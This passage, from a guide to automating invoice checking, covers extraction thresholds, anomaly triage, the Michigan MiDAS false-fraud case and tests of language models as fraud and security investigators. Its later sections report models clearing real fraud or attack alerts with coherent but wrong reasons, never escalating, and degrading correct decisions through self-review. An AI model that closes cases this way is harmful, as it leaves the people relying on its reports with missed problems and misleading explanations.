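Even the average is not exact, because the standard proof requires an error measure that never rises when the threshold rises, and the accepted error rate can rise. In the table above, if the fields scored between 0.85 and 0.90 had contained no errors, the rate at 0.85 would be 18 ÷ 400, or 4.5%, and the rule would choose 0.85 even though 0.90 fails. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the possible excess over the limit depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. In a test with 1,000 labelled images and a 10% limit, the necessary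 correction was about 0.6 percentage points. The correction should usually be small if the score ranks fields well.

A certified limit gives a stronger guarantee that at least 90% of those companies, or whatever share they choose in advance, would have a true error rate within the limit. Nine errors in 199 fields are far too many to certify a 5% limit at that 90% level. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 199 would contain nine or fewer errors about 46% of the time, so finding nine is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The sample would contain five or fewer errors only 6% of the time, so a 90% certificate allows at most five.

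That calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A company that tries many thresholds is likely to find one that passes by luck. With 15 independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false pass, the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a 79% chance of at least one false pass. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same fields, so their tests aren't independent and the real figure would be lower, but still too high.

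Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating the search as a series of statistical tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the labels.
2. For each one, calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit.
3. Keep the thresholds for which this probability is small enough, after allowing for the number of tests, and use the lowest of them.

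The simplest way to correct for testing several thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% by the number of thresholds. With 15 thresholds, each test has to meet a limit of 0.67%, so 199 accepted fields may contain at most two errors.

Testing in a fixed order is usually less wasteful. The company tests thresholds from highest to lowest, each at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. Five errors in 199 are then acceptable again, but one unlucky result ends the search. At a 5% limit, a threshold that accepts fewer than 45 sample fields fails even if all of them are correct, so the search should start at a threshold that accepts at least 45.

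Jin and colleagues use Learn-then-Test in the OCBC system and run separate tests for different field types. Angelopoulos found Learn-then-Test more cautious than the average methods on every task where he compared them, so a company that uses it should expect to review more fields.

Setting thresholds by rule of thumb is also risky. Kotte tested six language models on extraction, question answering and classification, and found that such thresholds missed their error targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Even certified thresholds can fail on new kinds of document. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the models' overall error rate was above the target, 14 of the 16 thresholds let through more errors than the target allowed.

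### Three failures on real receipts

Gurram tested these methods on the same fields he used in his grounding test, 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts. Because only 49% of the fields were correct, no method could accept more than about 54% of them at a 10% error limit. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The ordinary add-one rule failed in three ways, which he studied mostly on an earlier set of 6,901 fields.

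Errors clustered within receipts, with a design effect between 1.84 and 2.45, so the sample gave roughly as much information as an independent sample half its size. The error rate among accepted fields averaged 10.5%, barely above the 10% limit, but it exceeded the limit in half of the splits. When Gurram set separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the average rose to 12.2%, and the rate exceeded the limit in 78% of splits.

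The second failure came from training the confidence score and setting the threshold on the same fields. The score had partly memorised those fields, so it looked more reliable than it was. The software accepted 41.6% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%, and 95% of splits exceeded the limit. With separate receipts for the two steps, it accepted 26.6% with an error rate of 9.2%. A simple score with five parameters was almost unaffected, so a company could use the wrong procedure for years without harm until it switched to a more powerful score.

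Tied scores caused the third failure. During one run, the software silently skipped a signal that measured how well the text on the receipt supported each value. The number of distinct scores fell from 1,702 in the earlier set to 257, and hundreds of fields near the top had identical scores. A threshold must accept or reject all fields with the same score together. The smallest group the software could accept contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so the software could not certify a 10% error limit. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the same signal to zero in the intact data, which cut certified coverage from 3.0% to 0.1%.

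Ties can also arise without a fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different confidence values on the receipts. Before setting a threshold, a company should count the distinct scores and see how many fields share the highest ones.

After fixing these problems, Gurram compared several kinds of guarantee on the full set, all with a 10% limit:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Splits above 10% |
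|---|---|---|---|
| On average, with a trained score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| On average, with a simple score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 14 of 40 |
| Certified, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| Certified, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | None |
| Certified, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | None |

An average guarantee gives a single company little assurance. In the first row, a company would have exceeded its limit almost half the time. The excess may be small, though, and a company that can tolerate 11% instead of 10% might reasonably prefer to accept nearly twice as many fields.

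The drop from 32% to 17% and 6% overstates how much certification reduces coverage, because the certified methods used the simple score. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison, since both use the simple score and the same three groups of fields. Between those rows, certification lowered coverage by about four percentage points and reduced the number of failures from 14 to one.

The strictest method has the most realistic assumption, but it accepted no fields in 19 of the 40 splits. It also limits a different quantity, the average error rate per document. When Gurram trained the score on separate receipts for this method too, coverage fell to 0.6%. With 800 labelled receipts of this difficulty, a certificate that fully accounts for clustering is close to useless.

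Gurram also had three people independently check 149 fields that the trained score had accepted. Two were wrong (1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 4.8%). Based on the automatic labels, the error rate was 9.7%. Gurram attributes the gap to the strictness of those labels, since 21% of the fields labeled wrong were right.

That explanation is incomplete. Removing 21% of the errors would lower the rate from 9.7% to only about 7.7%. To reach 1.3%, almost 87% of the errors among accepted fields would have to be labelling mistakes. This is possible, since a field marked as wrong is more likely to be right if it has a high score. Whatever the reason, the threshold was much stricter than a 10% limit required, and the software sent many correct fields to review.

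### Separate thresholds

A single limit for all fields can hide a serious problem in one of them. Suppose the software accepts 900 supplier names with 18 errors and 100 account numbers with 32 errors. The overall error rate is 5%, but almost a third of the accepted account numbers are wrong. Accuracy often differs between fields. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), it was 90% for invoice numbers and 80% for IBANs, where the software often confused characters such as 0 and O. A field whose errors are expensive should therefore have its own limit.

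For the remaining fields, separate thresholds help only if the score does not already capture a real difference between groups. Gurram divided the receipt fields into three groups by how clearly each value matched a place on the page. With the simple score, separate thresholds for these groups raised coverage under the average guarantee from 12.8% to 21.2% and roughly doubled certified coverage. With the trained score, which already accounted for the match and the type of field, separate thresholds reduced coverage slightly, from 31.8% to 30.7%, and pushed the error rate above the limit.

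The benefit of separate thresholds also disappeared on easier material. On a set of scanned forms where about 68% of fields were correct, a single threshold certified 28.0% of fields, while separate thresholds certified only 14.9%. The certified gain also did not appear when other models read the same receipts. A company should therefore first include field type as an input to the score, if it can train one, and use separate thresholds only if a test on its own documents shows a gain.

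Every split also leaves less data for each group. If the imaginary company labels 2,000 fields, it has 200 for each of the ten field names. Certifying a 1% limit with 90% confidence takes at least 230 accepted fields without an error, so none of the ten groups could pass. If the company wants 90% confidence in all ten limits together, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 459 fields per group. Splitting each group again by document type would make the shortage much worse. Two or three groups based on how serious an error would be, with a larger sample for account numbers, would be more practical.

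Thresholds by value follow from the cost rule, because misreading a large total usually costs more. However, the company should not choose the threshold from the extracted total alone. If the software reads 12,500.00 as 125.00, that error would put the invoice in the low-value group, where the check is looser. The amount on the purchase order or the supplier's usual bill is a safer basis for choosing the group.

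## Turning anomaly scores into cases for review

A clerk can usually settle a doubtful extraction by looking at the page, but the page rarely shows why an anomaly detector flagged an invoice. Someone has to investigate, so a false flag takes much more time than an unnecessary check of one field.

### Three ways to score one amount

Suppose a supplier's last 12 invoices averaged 1,250, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 150. The next invoice is for 1,850.

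A rule compares the amount with a limit. If the company flags anything more than 50% above the supplier's average, the limit is 1,875 and this invoice passes. The rule's score is either 0 or 1, so an invoice for 1,850 gets the same score as one for 1,250.

A statistical model measures the distance from the supplier's usual amount. The simplest version is the z-score:

$$z=\frac{1850-1250}{150}=4$$

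Amounts four standard deviations above the average are rare, so most thresholds would flag this invoice. The method works without examples of fraud, but it needs a clean history. If 1,250 was misread as 12,500 on one of the 12 past invoices, the average rises to about 2,190 and the standard deviation to more than 3,000, which puts the new invoice slightly below the average. Using the median instead of the average largely avoids this problem.

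A z-score of 4 means only that an invoice's amount is unusual, which a rush order could explain. A classifier trained on past invoices that investigators marked as proper or improper combines the amount with other facts. It might score the same invoice at 0.03 if the bank account is familiar, or at 0.40 if the account changed last week. After calibration, the score estimates the probability that the invoice is improper.

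Companies can combine several methods. Kim, Locke and colleagues, in *Challenges in Adopting Artificial Intelligence Based User Input Verification Framework*, describe software in which manufacturers enter their chemical use for environmental reports. The software takes a weighted average of four anomaly scores, one of them a z-score. Entries that score between 0.5 and 0.75 count as moderate anomalies, and those that score higher count as severe. The researchers call these limits initial heuristics, which users can change.

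Some problems can't be detected from a single amount alone. A large heating bill is normal in January but unusual in July. Five invoices for 4,900 in one week may each look ordinary, but together they are suspicious if invoices above 5,000 need a second approval.

The period over which software adds up amounts can also cause false flags. Kim, Locke and colleagues give an example in *Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation*, a follow-up report on the same software. A user enters 1.5 on each of three consecutive days and then 1.5 once a week. Weekly totals make the first week look too high, at 4.5. Spreading the later entries over five working days makes them look too low, at 0.3 a day. One expert thought nothing was wrong, because every entry was 1.5. A supplier that switches from weekly to monthly invoices would cause the same false flags.

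### Twenty improper invoices in 10,000

Most flags are false when real problems are rare, even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose 20 of the imaginary company's 10,000 monthly invoices are improper. The detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the proper ones. Reviewers then receive 16 real problems and about 200 false flags:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.80\times 20}{0.80\times 20+0.02\times 9{,}980}=\frac{16}{215.6}\approx 7.4\%$$

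At an assumed 20 minutes per flag, the investigations take about 72 hours a month, or four and a half hours for each real problem found. Finding all 20 improper invoices would raise precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 13.8%. To reach the 20% precision of the earlier illustration, the detector could flag at most 0.64% of proper invoices, or 64 a month.

Changing the threshold trades missed cases for work. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two are invented.

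| Threshold | Proper invoices flagged | Problems found | Problems missed | False flags | Precision | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5% | 10 | 10 | 50 | 16.7% | 20 |
| Middle | 2% | 16 | 4 | 200 | 7.4% | 72 |
| Low | 10% | 19 | 1 | 998 | 1.9% | 339 |

The company should look at the cost of each additional problem found. If it lowers the threshold from high to middle, reviewers find six more problems in 52 more hours, which is about €350 each at €40 an hour. If it lowers the threshold from middle to low, they find three more in another 267 hours, or about €3,600 each. Using the low threshold is worthwhile only if a typical improper invoice would cost the company more than that.

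Some detectors produce more alerts than any team could investigate. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates workloads for a hypothetical volume of transactions, assuming 20 minutes per alert. A trained classifier would produce about 255 alerts a day, enough for 12 to 14 analysts, while simple rules would produce about 533,000. With that many alerts, analysts would have to choose cases arbitrarily, which would bias what they investigate.

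### From a flag to a closed case

The first step is to group flags that probably have the same cause. If a supplier raises its prices, 30 invoices may exceed their usual amounts, and one investigator should handle them as one case. Grouping by supplier can also reveal a pattern, such as a new telephone number followed by a new bank account.

Investigators then need to decide which anomalies to review first. Kim, Locke and colleagues found that anomalies with similar scores can differ greatly in size, so their software also ranks them by absolute and relative distance from the median. For invoices, a sensible ranking multiplies the probability of a problem by the money at risk. A bill that rises from 50,000 to 60,000 matters more than one that rises from 30 to 120, even though the smaller bill has quadrupled.

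An investigator should first check whether the system misread the document, because that is the easiest explanation to check. They should then review the purchase order, the goods receipt and earlier invoices before calling the supplier.

A flag is more useful if it includes a reason in plain words. When the chemical reporting software displayed only a score, experts asked how they could justify it. Kim, Locke and colleagues replaced the score with sentences, such as one explaining that 31 days had passed between two reports that the user normally filed a day apart. These sentences only describe the anomaly, so the investigator still has to find the business reason, such as a factory closure.

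The decision needs more than two options. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, use "dismiss", "monitor" and "escalate" for money-laundering alerts. An invoice workflow could use these rules:

| Decision | Evidence required | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Close as a misreading | The page shows a different value | A clerk corrects the field and the detector scores the invoice again |
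| Close as legitimate | An order, a contract or a confirmed call explains the difference | The company pays and records the reason |
| Return to the supplier | The invoice conflicts with the order or receipt | The supplier sends a credit note or a new invoice |
| Monitor | The amount is small and the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed | The case reopens on a set date or at the next flag |
| Escalate | The supplier does not confirm a new account, the document looks forged, or the deadline passes without an answer | Payment waits and the head of fraud investigations takes over |

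A search that finds nothing is not enough to close a case as legitimate, because the investigator may have searched under the wrong name or date. The record should distinguish "legitimate" from "not proven", because it may later be used to train a classifier.

Suppression, which stops the software from repeating known false alarms, saves a lot of work but can hide fraud. Kim, Locke and colleagues suppress anomalies that experts have marked as false. They also group similar patterns of use and ask experts which groups are normal, so that software can filter out similar cases later.

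For payments, a suppression should cover one supplier and one kind of flag, and it should expire. If a heating supplier's bills triple every winter, the company can suppress amount flags until March for bills up to four times the usual size. A change to the supplier's bank account should still raise a flag. Someone other than the person who requested the suppression should approve it and check a few of the invoices it hides.

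The first version of the software used the same settings for two of the more than 100 client companies, but settings that suited one did not suit the other. Kim, Locke and colleagues therefore let users choose how to group their data by site and period. They sent anomalies out in the monthly report that clients already used, so giving feedback took little extra effort. Experts still disagreed about what counted as an anomaly, and there were no correct answers to measure accuracy against. A company in that position should have two people judge some of the same flags before it trusts either person's labels.

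### MiDAS: flags that became fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases against benefit claimants automatically, without an investigation. The State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023) dates this practice from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015. The system also searched six years of older claims, so some affected claims were from 2007.

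About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), a technology policy programme. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) counts more than 50,000 potential fraud cases and reports that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the 93% applied to findings that no human had reviewed, so it should not be applied to every case. At that point the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false and was still checking others.

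An error rate of 93% means a precision of 7%, almost the same as in the invoice example. Such a detector can still be useful if investigators clear the innocent cases before anyone acts, but Michigan acted without clearing them first. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) describes the wrongful seizure of pay, income tax refunds and other assets without due process. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically.

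In 2017 the state settled a lawsuit by the United Auto Workers union and others. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could receive money for the harm, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval fifteen months later. The settlement covers only people whose assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to the AI Incident Database, so many of those falsely accused received nothing.

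A company or agency can prevent this failure by setting up its software so that only a named investigator can record a finding of fraud. Laws that limit automated decisions may require human involvement anyway.

### Language models as investigators

Some organisations want language models to investigate cases first and pass only the serious ones to people. Results so far depend heavily on the task.

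Models did well at comparing names and addresses. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) ran 2,756 comparisons between entries on American sanctions lists and exact, similar or unrelated text. On average, four large models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional text-matching method and found 11% more true matches. In the invoice example, a 92% cut would leave 16 false flags and the 16 real problems, a precision of 50%. But half of the test pairs were true matches, which are far rarer in real payments. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield propose sending them only the uncertain pairs.

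Deciding whether behaviour is criminal is harder. Torres and colleagues compared several methods on synthetic money-laundering alerts:

| Method | Precision of escalations | Share of suspicious alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% |
| Classifier using alert data | 42% | 66% |
| Classifier using the network of transactions | 46% | 71% |
| Language model without retrieved evidence | 31% | 60% |
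| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% |
| The same, with tests of changed facts | 53% | 75% |

In the last row, software changes or removes a fact that the model relied on and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. Retrieved evidence made the largest difference. With it, 96% of the model's citations referred to evidence that existed, compared with 62% without it.

A language model's decisions can also be less accurate than those based on an existing score alone. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, on 60 uncertain cases from a synthetic payment dataset, half of them fraudulent. The model could look up the transaction, the classifier's score, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% when every case with a score of at least 0.5 was labeled fraud.

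The difference is only four cases, too few to show that the classifier is better in general, but the errors do have a clear pattern. The model overruled the classifier eight times, always to clear a transaction, and was wrong six times. Each time it relied on the transaction's similarity to a legitimate past case. Its written reasons were coherent even when it was wrong, and it never used the option to escalate.

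In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to dismiss real problems. They gave GPT-4.1, another old model, 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The model had to search the surrounding records and dismiss or escalate each alert. Across five common ways of organising this work, it missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts.

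Empty searches were a major cause of missed attacks. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking the model to review its own answers introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

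Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a sufficiently complete search. This reduced missed attacks to 3.1%, but the share of alerts sent to people rose from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%.

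The improvement may be smaller on less uniform alerts. In this test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, and those rules produced no harmless alerts. Someone who knew this could have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms by escalating every alert from those two rules. The new design caught 96.9%. The study is therefore better evidence that models close cases too easily than that the redesign would work elsewhere.

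Newer models may do better, but a company should test any model against the anomaly score it already uses, on cases with known answers. Until the model outperforms that score, it can collect documents and draft a summary while a person closes the case.

### A live detector at OCBC

OCBC, the bank behind the extraction study described earlier, has published results from a live system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe replacing a set of rules with a classifier that uses 280 facts about each customer. A language model turns the ten strongest reasons for a score into a short text, and analysts make the decision.

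| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed alerts, calculated from these figures | About 129 | About 269 |
| False alerts, calculated from these figures | About 82 | About 33 |

Confirmed cases roughly doubled while false alerts fell by more than half. This is a large improvement, but it covers only one month and three analysts. The published numbers are also not fully consistent: analysts reportedly reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would make 400 cases, but the reported total is 302. Because the analysts saw the model's reasons before deciding, some of the higher confirmation rate could come from their tendency to agree with it.

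The explanations also need checking. In a test on 20 confirmed cases, the model that OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The three models tested sometimes exaggerated a fact's influence, occasionally by a factor of ten. Analysts still found the written explanations easier to use than charts.

The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, and this limit determined much of the design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that the system finds 81.6% of mules at a threshold of 0.8, but they measured this only on cases that analysts had reviewed. Nobody investigated the other cases, so the share of all mules that the system finds is unknown.

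### Checking what the detector did not flag

The imaginary company has the same problem. It doesn't know that four of its 9,784 unflagged invoices are improper. It can look for improper invoices with two kinds of sample.

A random sample can contain any kind of problem, including one that the detector scores as normal, but problems are so rare that the sample may include none. If the company checks 100 random unflagged invoices a month and finds nothing wrong in a year, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of unflagged invoices are improper. That could still be 24 a month, more than the detector finds. A random sample of this size can expose a very bad detector but cannot confirm that this one finds 80% of problems.

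Invoices just below the threshold are more likely to be improper than other unflagged invoices. If two of the 100 highest-scoring unflagged invoices are improper, lowering the threshold to include all 100 would take about 33 more hours of review and catch two more problems. The company can compare that time with the cost of missing a problem. It cannot use this sample to estimate how many problems the detector misses in total, because a new kind of fraud may have a very low score.

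The company has to weight the two samples when it combines them. If it checks all 100 invoices just below the threshold and 100 of the other 9,684, each problem in the first group counts once, while each problem found in the second represents about 97. Finding just one problem in the second group therefore adds about 97 to the estimate, so the company should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

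Random checks also use the time that automation was meant to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated such checks on past online payments. A payment type could skip review only if random checks showed, with a margin for chance, that at most 2% of approved payments were fraudulent. Checking 5% of the payments that would otherwise skip review brought the total workload to 27.0% of all payments. Checking 10% reduced it to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automatic approvals. At 30%, the added checks raised the workload to 37.6%.

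One decision record in the study shows what such a system should store. It lists the highest score eligible for automatic approval (0.0373), the number of completed checks (6,643, with 85 errors), the average age of the evidence (15 days), and an upper estimate of the error rate (1.906%). The system then approved 2,777 payments, and 41 of them (1.48%) were later found to be fraudulent.

Fraud often becomes known only after a complaint or an investigation, so the age of the evidence matters. Deng proves that past checks cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how much fraud could have changed since. The company has to choose that assumption in advance, and sparse past data may not help much.

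### What happens when only flagged cases have answers

If the company investigates only its 216 flagged invoices, it finds 16 problems and misses the four among the unflagged invoices. If it then treats every unflagged invoice as proper, it will calculate a detection rate of 16 out of 16, when the true rate is 80%. If a better detector later flags the four missed invoices, the company will wrongly count them as false flags based on its old records.

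The error then enters the training data. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that only a small subset of card payments, the riskiest ones, can be labeled quickly. A classifier trained on this subset learns little about fraud that looks ordinary.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) shows in a simulation that investigating more claims does not necessarily correct a fraud model's estimates. Two characteristics of an insurance claim raised the chance of fraud, and each had a true weight of 1. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, it kept choosing claims with both characteristics at their maximum. The insurer could learn only the sum of the weights from those claims, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit as well as the true ones. After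 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on the wrong values.

To correct this, the researchers choose claims at random, each with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. This method recovered the correct weights in the same simulation, but they have not proved that it always works.

The remedy reduces the number of problems found. In the invoice example, flagged invoices contain 80% of all problems, so with accurate scores they would get about 80% of the investigations. About 43 of the 216 investigations would go to unflagged invoices, and the company would find about 13 problems a month instead of 16. A smaller random share would reduce this loss and is probably a better start for a company with few investigators.

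Investigators can add to the bias. In their follow-up report, Kim, Locke and colleagues describe experts who could not explain an anomaly and turned to the model for the reason. If they accept its answer and the model trains on their decision, the model learns from its own output. OCBC's system carries a similar risk because customer age influenced its scores most, and older people were more likely to be flagged. If analysts mainly investigate older customers, they will mainly find older mules, and the next version may rely on age even more.

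Stronger models can still learn from the wrong labels, and a high score against past decisions mostly measures how well a new system repeats those decisions. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of 308 delivery couriers were stealing orders. It labelled earlier couriers as thieves if the company's risk software had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 0.932 on later data, but this was measured against the same kind of label, which was reliable in only one direction. The task's instructions had recommended using this history, and the model's note called the labels proxies.

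## Using past records to inform a decision

Even if a company never trains a model on old decisions, enrichment can carry a mistake from an old record into a new case.

### Four kinds of enrichment

None of the ten fields extracted from the 1,250.00 invoice for 100 chair covers contains an account code, the number that assigns a cost to a category in the company's books, such as furnishings or repairs. Software can suggest a code from the supplier's earlier invoices.

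To find those invoices, the software has to match the new one to a master record, the company's official entry for that supplier. Matching by name alone works badly at this scale. With 10,000 invoices a month and 2,000 suppliers, there are 20 million possible pairs, so a comparison that wrongly matches one pair in a million would produce 20 false matches a month. Matching on the tax number and using the name as confirmation is safer. If the two point to different suppliers, a clerk should decide.

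The software then retrieves similar past cases. Suppose 11 of the supplier's 12 earlier invoices have the code 6200 for furnishings, and one has 6350 for repairs. Which invoices count as similar depends on which code the software is trying to assign. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), an article on Northeastern University's website, points out that an invoice from the same supplier is a good guide to the supplier code but may be a poor guide to the account code if the company bought something else. The software should therefore compare the items purchased as well.

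The article also recommends showing reviewers counterexamples, meaning similar invoices with a different code. Here the exception was a bill for mending damaged covers. By comparing it with the others, the clerk can see what separates the two codes, which the figure "11 of 12" does not show. Finding useful counterexamples automatically is an open research problem.

Past records can also fill in a missing value. If the invoice has no due date, the software can calculate one from the 30 days that this supplier usually allows.

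Finally, software can calculate a risk score from details in the supplier's record, such as how often its invoices had problems and how recently its bank account changed. The score should count only confirmed problems, not flags alone. Most of the company's flags are false, so a score that counted them would mostly penalise honest suppliers. If the detector then used that score, those suppliers would get even more flags.

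### Checking a record before using it

A past record can be accurate and still be wrong for the case at hand. Five checks cover most of the ways this happens:

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does the record belong to this supplier? | Two firms have similar names, and one gets the other's account code |
| Date | Did the record apply on the date in question? | The software uses payment terms that the supplier has since changed |
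| Purpose | May the company use the record for this decision? | A freelancer's medical note raises their risk score |
| Source | Who or what supplied the value? | A model's guess looks like a clerk's entry |
| Availability | Did the company have the information when it decided? | A test on January's invoices uses corrections from June |

Checking whether a record was available at the time matters most when a company tests its software or reviews an old decision. If it tests the software on January's invoices using today's files, the software can use corrections made after January, and the results will overstate its accuracy. Each record therefore needs two dates, one for when it took effect and one for when it entered the file. Suppose a new price applies from 1 March but reaches the file on 20 March. A clerk who approved an invoice at the old price on 10 March made the right decision with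 the information available.

The purpose check also applies to stored corrections. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on systems that save and reuse feedback, warns that the saved feedback may contain private information and have to comply with data protection rules.

A value inferred from past invoices needs a visible label, such as "due date 14 May, inferred from the usual 30 days", with links to those invoices. The label also has to stay with the value when the data moves. If the accounting system has only one column for due dates, the next program will receive 14 May as though the supplier had printed it on the invoice. If there is nowhere to put the label, leaving the field blank is better.

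Reviewers need to be able to open the past cases. A clerk who opens them might notice that all 11 furnishings invoices predate a change in the company's accounting rules.

### One wrong code over six months

Suppose a new supplier rents printers to the company for 1,000 net a month. The correct account code is 6400, equipment rental. In January there are no earlier invoices, so a language model suggests a code from the invoice's text alone. It picks 6100, office supplies, with a score just above the threshold, and the company accepts the code without review.

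In February, the software finds January's invoice and suggests code 6100 again. The table compares this mixed history with one in which only codes that a person has confirmed count as precedents.

| Month | Mixed history: precedents | Mixed history: code booked | Confirmed records only: precedents | Confirmed records only: code booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 6100 | None | 6100 |
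| February | 1 of 1 for 6100 | 6100 | None, so a clerk reviews it | 6400 |
| March | 2 of 2 for 6100 | 6100 | 2 of 2 for 6400 | 6400 |
| April | 3 of 3 for 6100 | 6100 | 2 of 2 for 6400 | 6400 |
| May | 4 of 4 for 6100 | 6100 | 2 of 2 for 6400 | 6400 |
| June | 5 of 5 for 6100 | 6100 | 2 of 2 for 6400 | 6400 |

With the mixed history, the company has booked 6,000 to the wrong account by the end of June. The five matching precedents all copy one unreviewed guess, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. A clerk who opens the June invoice has little reason to doubt the code, and if the clerk approves it, the error would then count as a human decision.

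Separating the records does not prevent the error in January. But in February the software finds no confirmed precedent and sends the invoice to a clerk, who reads "monthly rental" and enters 6400. The clerk also corrects January's invoice, so there are two confirmed precedents in March. The number stays at two because the software accepts the later invoices without review.

The method depends on clerks checking the codes. Clicking "approve" below a code the software has already filled in is weak evidence that the clerk checked it, so for a supplier's first invoice the company could hide the suggestion and have the clerk choose the code. The extra work would be small. At thirty seconds per code, confirming one code a year for each of 2,000 suppliers would take about 17 hours, although suppliers that sell several kinds of goods would take longer.

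### Experiments with stored outputs

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the same loop in AI agents that save finished tasks and look them up as examples. It tested three agents based mainly on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers varied what it could add.

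| What the agent added to its examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Adding every output was worse than adding nothing for all three agents, though for network attacks the difference was tiny. The strict check simulates human review by comparing outputs with the correct answers, but real reviewers would let some errors through.

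The hospital result also comes from an extremely bad history, because an agent that is right 13% of the time fills its memory with mostly wrong outputs. A company with errors in 3% of its fields should expect much less damage overall, though a single supplier's history can still be entirely wrong, as with the printers.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting examples that had led to poor results. When they used the correct answers to identify poor results, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they used a language model instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model also removed good examples. Companies should be wary of using the same kind of model that made the errors to clean up their records.

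Some systems also store general rules that a model has inferred from past cases, such as "this supplier sells office supplies". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted, because the rule affected new records and a model later infers it again from them. They call this error reproduction. A company that deletes a wrong rule therefore has to recheck the invoices it coded while the rule was in use.

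The proposed alternative is to keep only the records of what happened, write new guidance for each task, and discard the guidance afterwards. On simulated household tasks, discarding the guidance instead of storing it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 92.7% to 96.0%. It also helped both models on a simulated shopping task. These results support storing past invoices rather than a model's conclusions about them, but the evidence that errors reproduced as described is only correlational.

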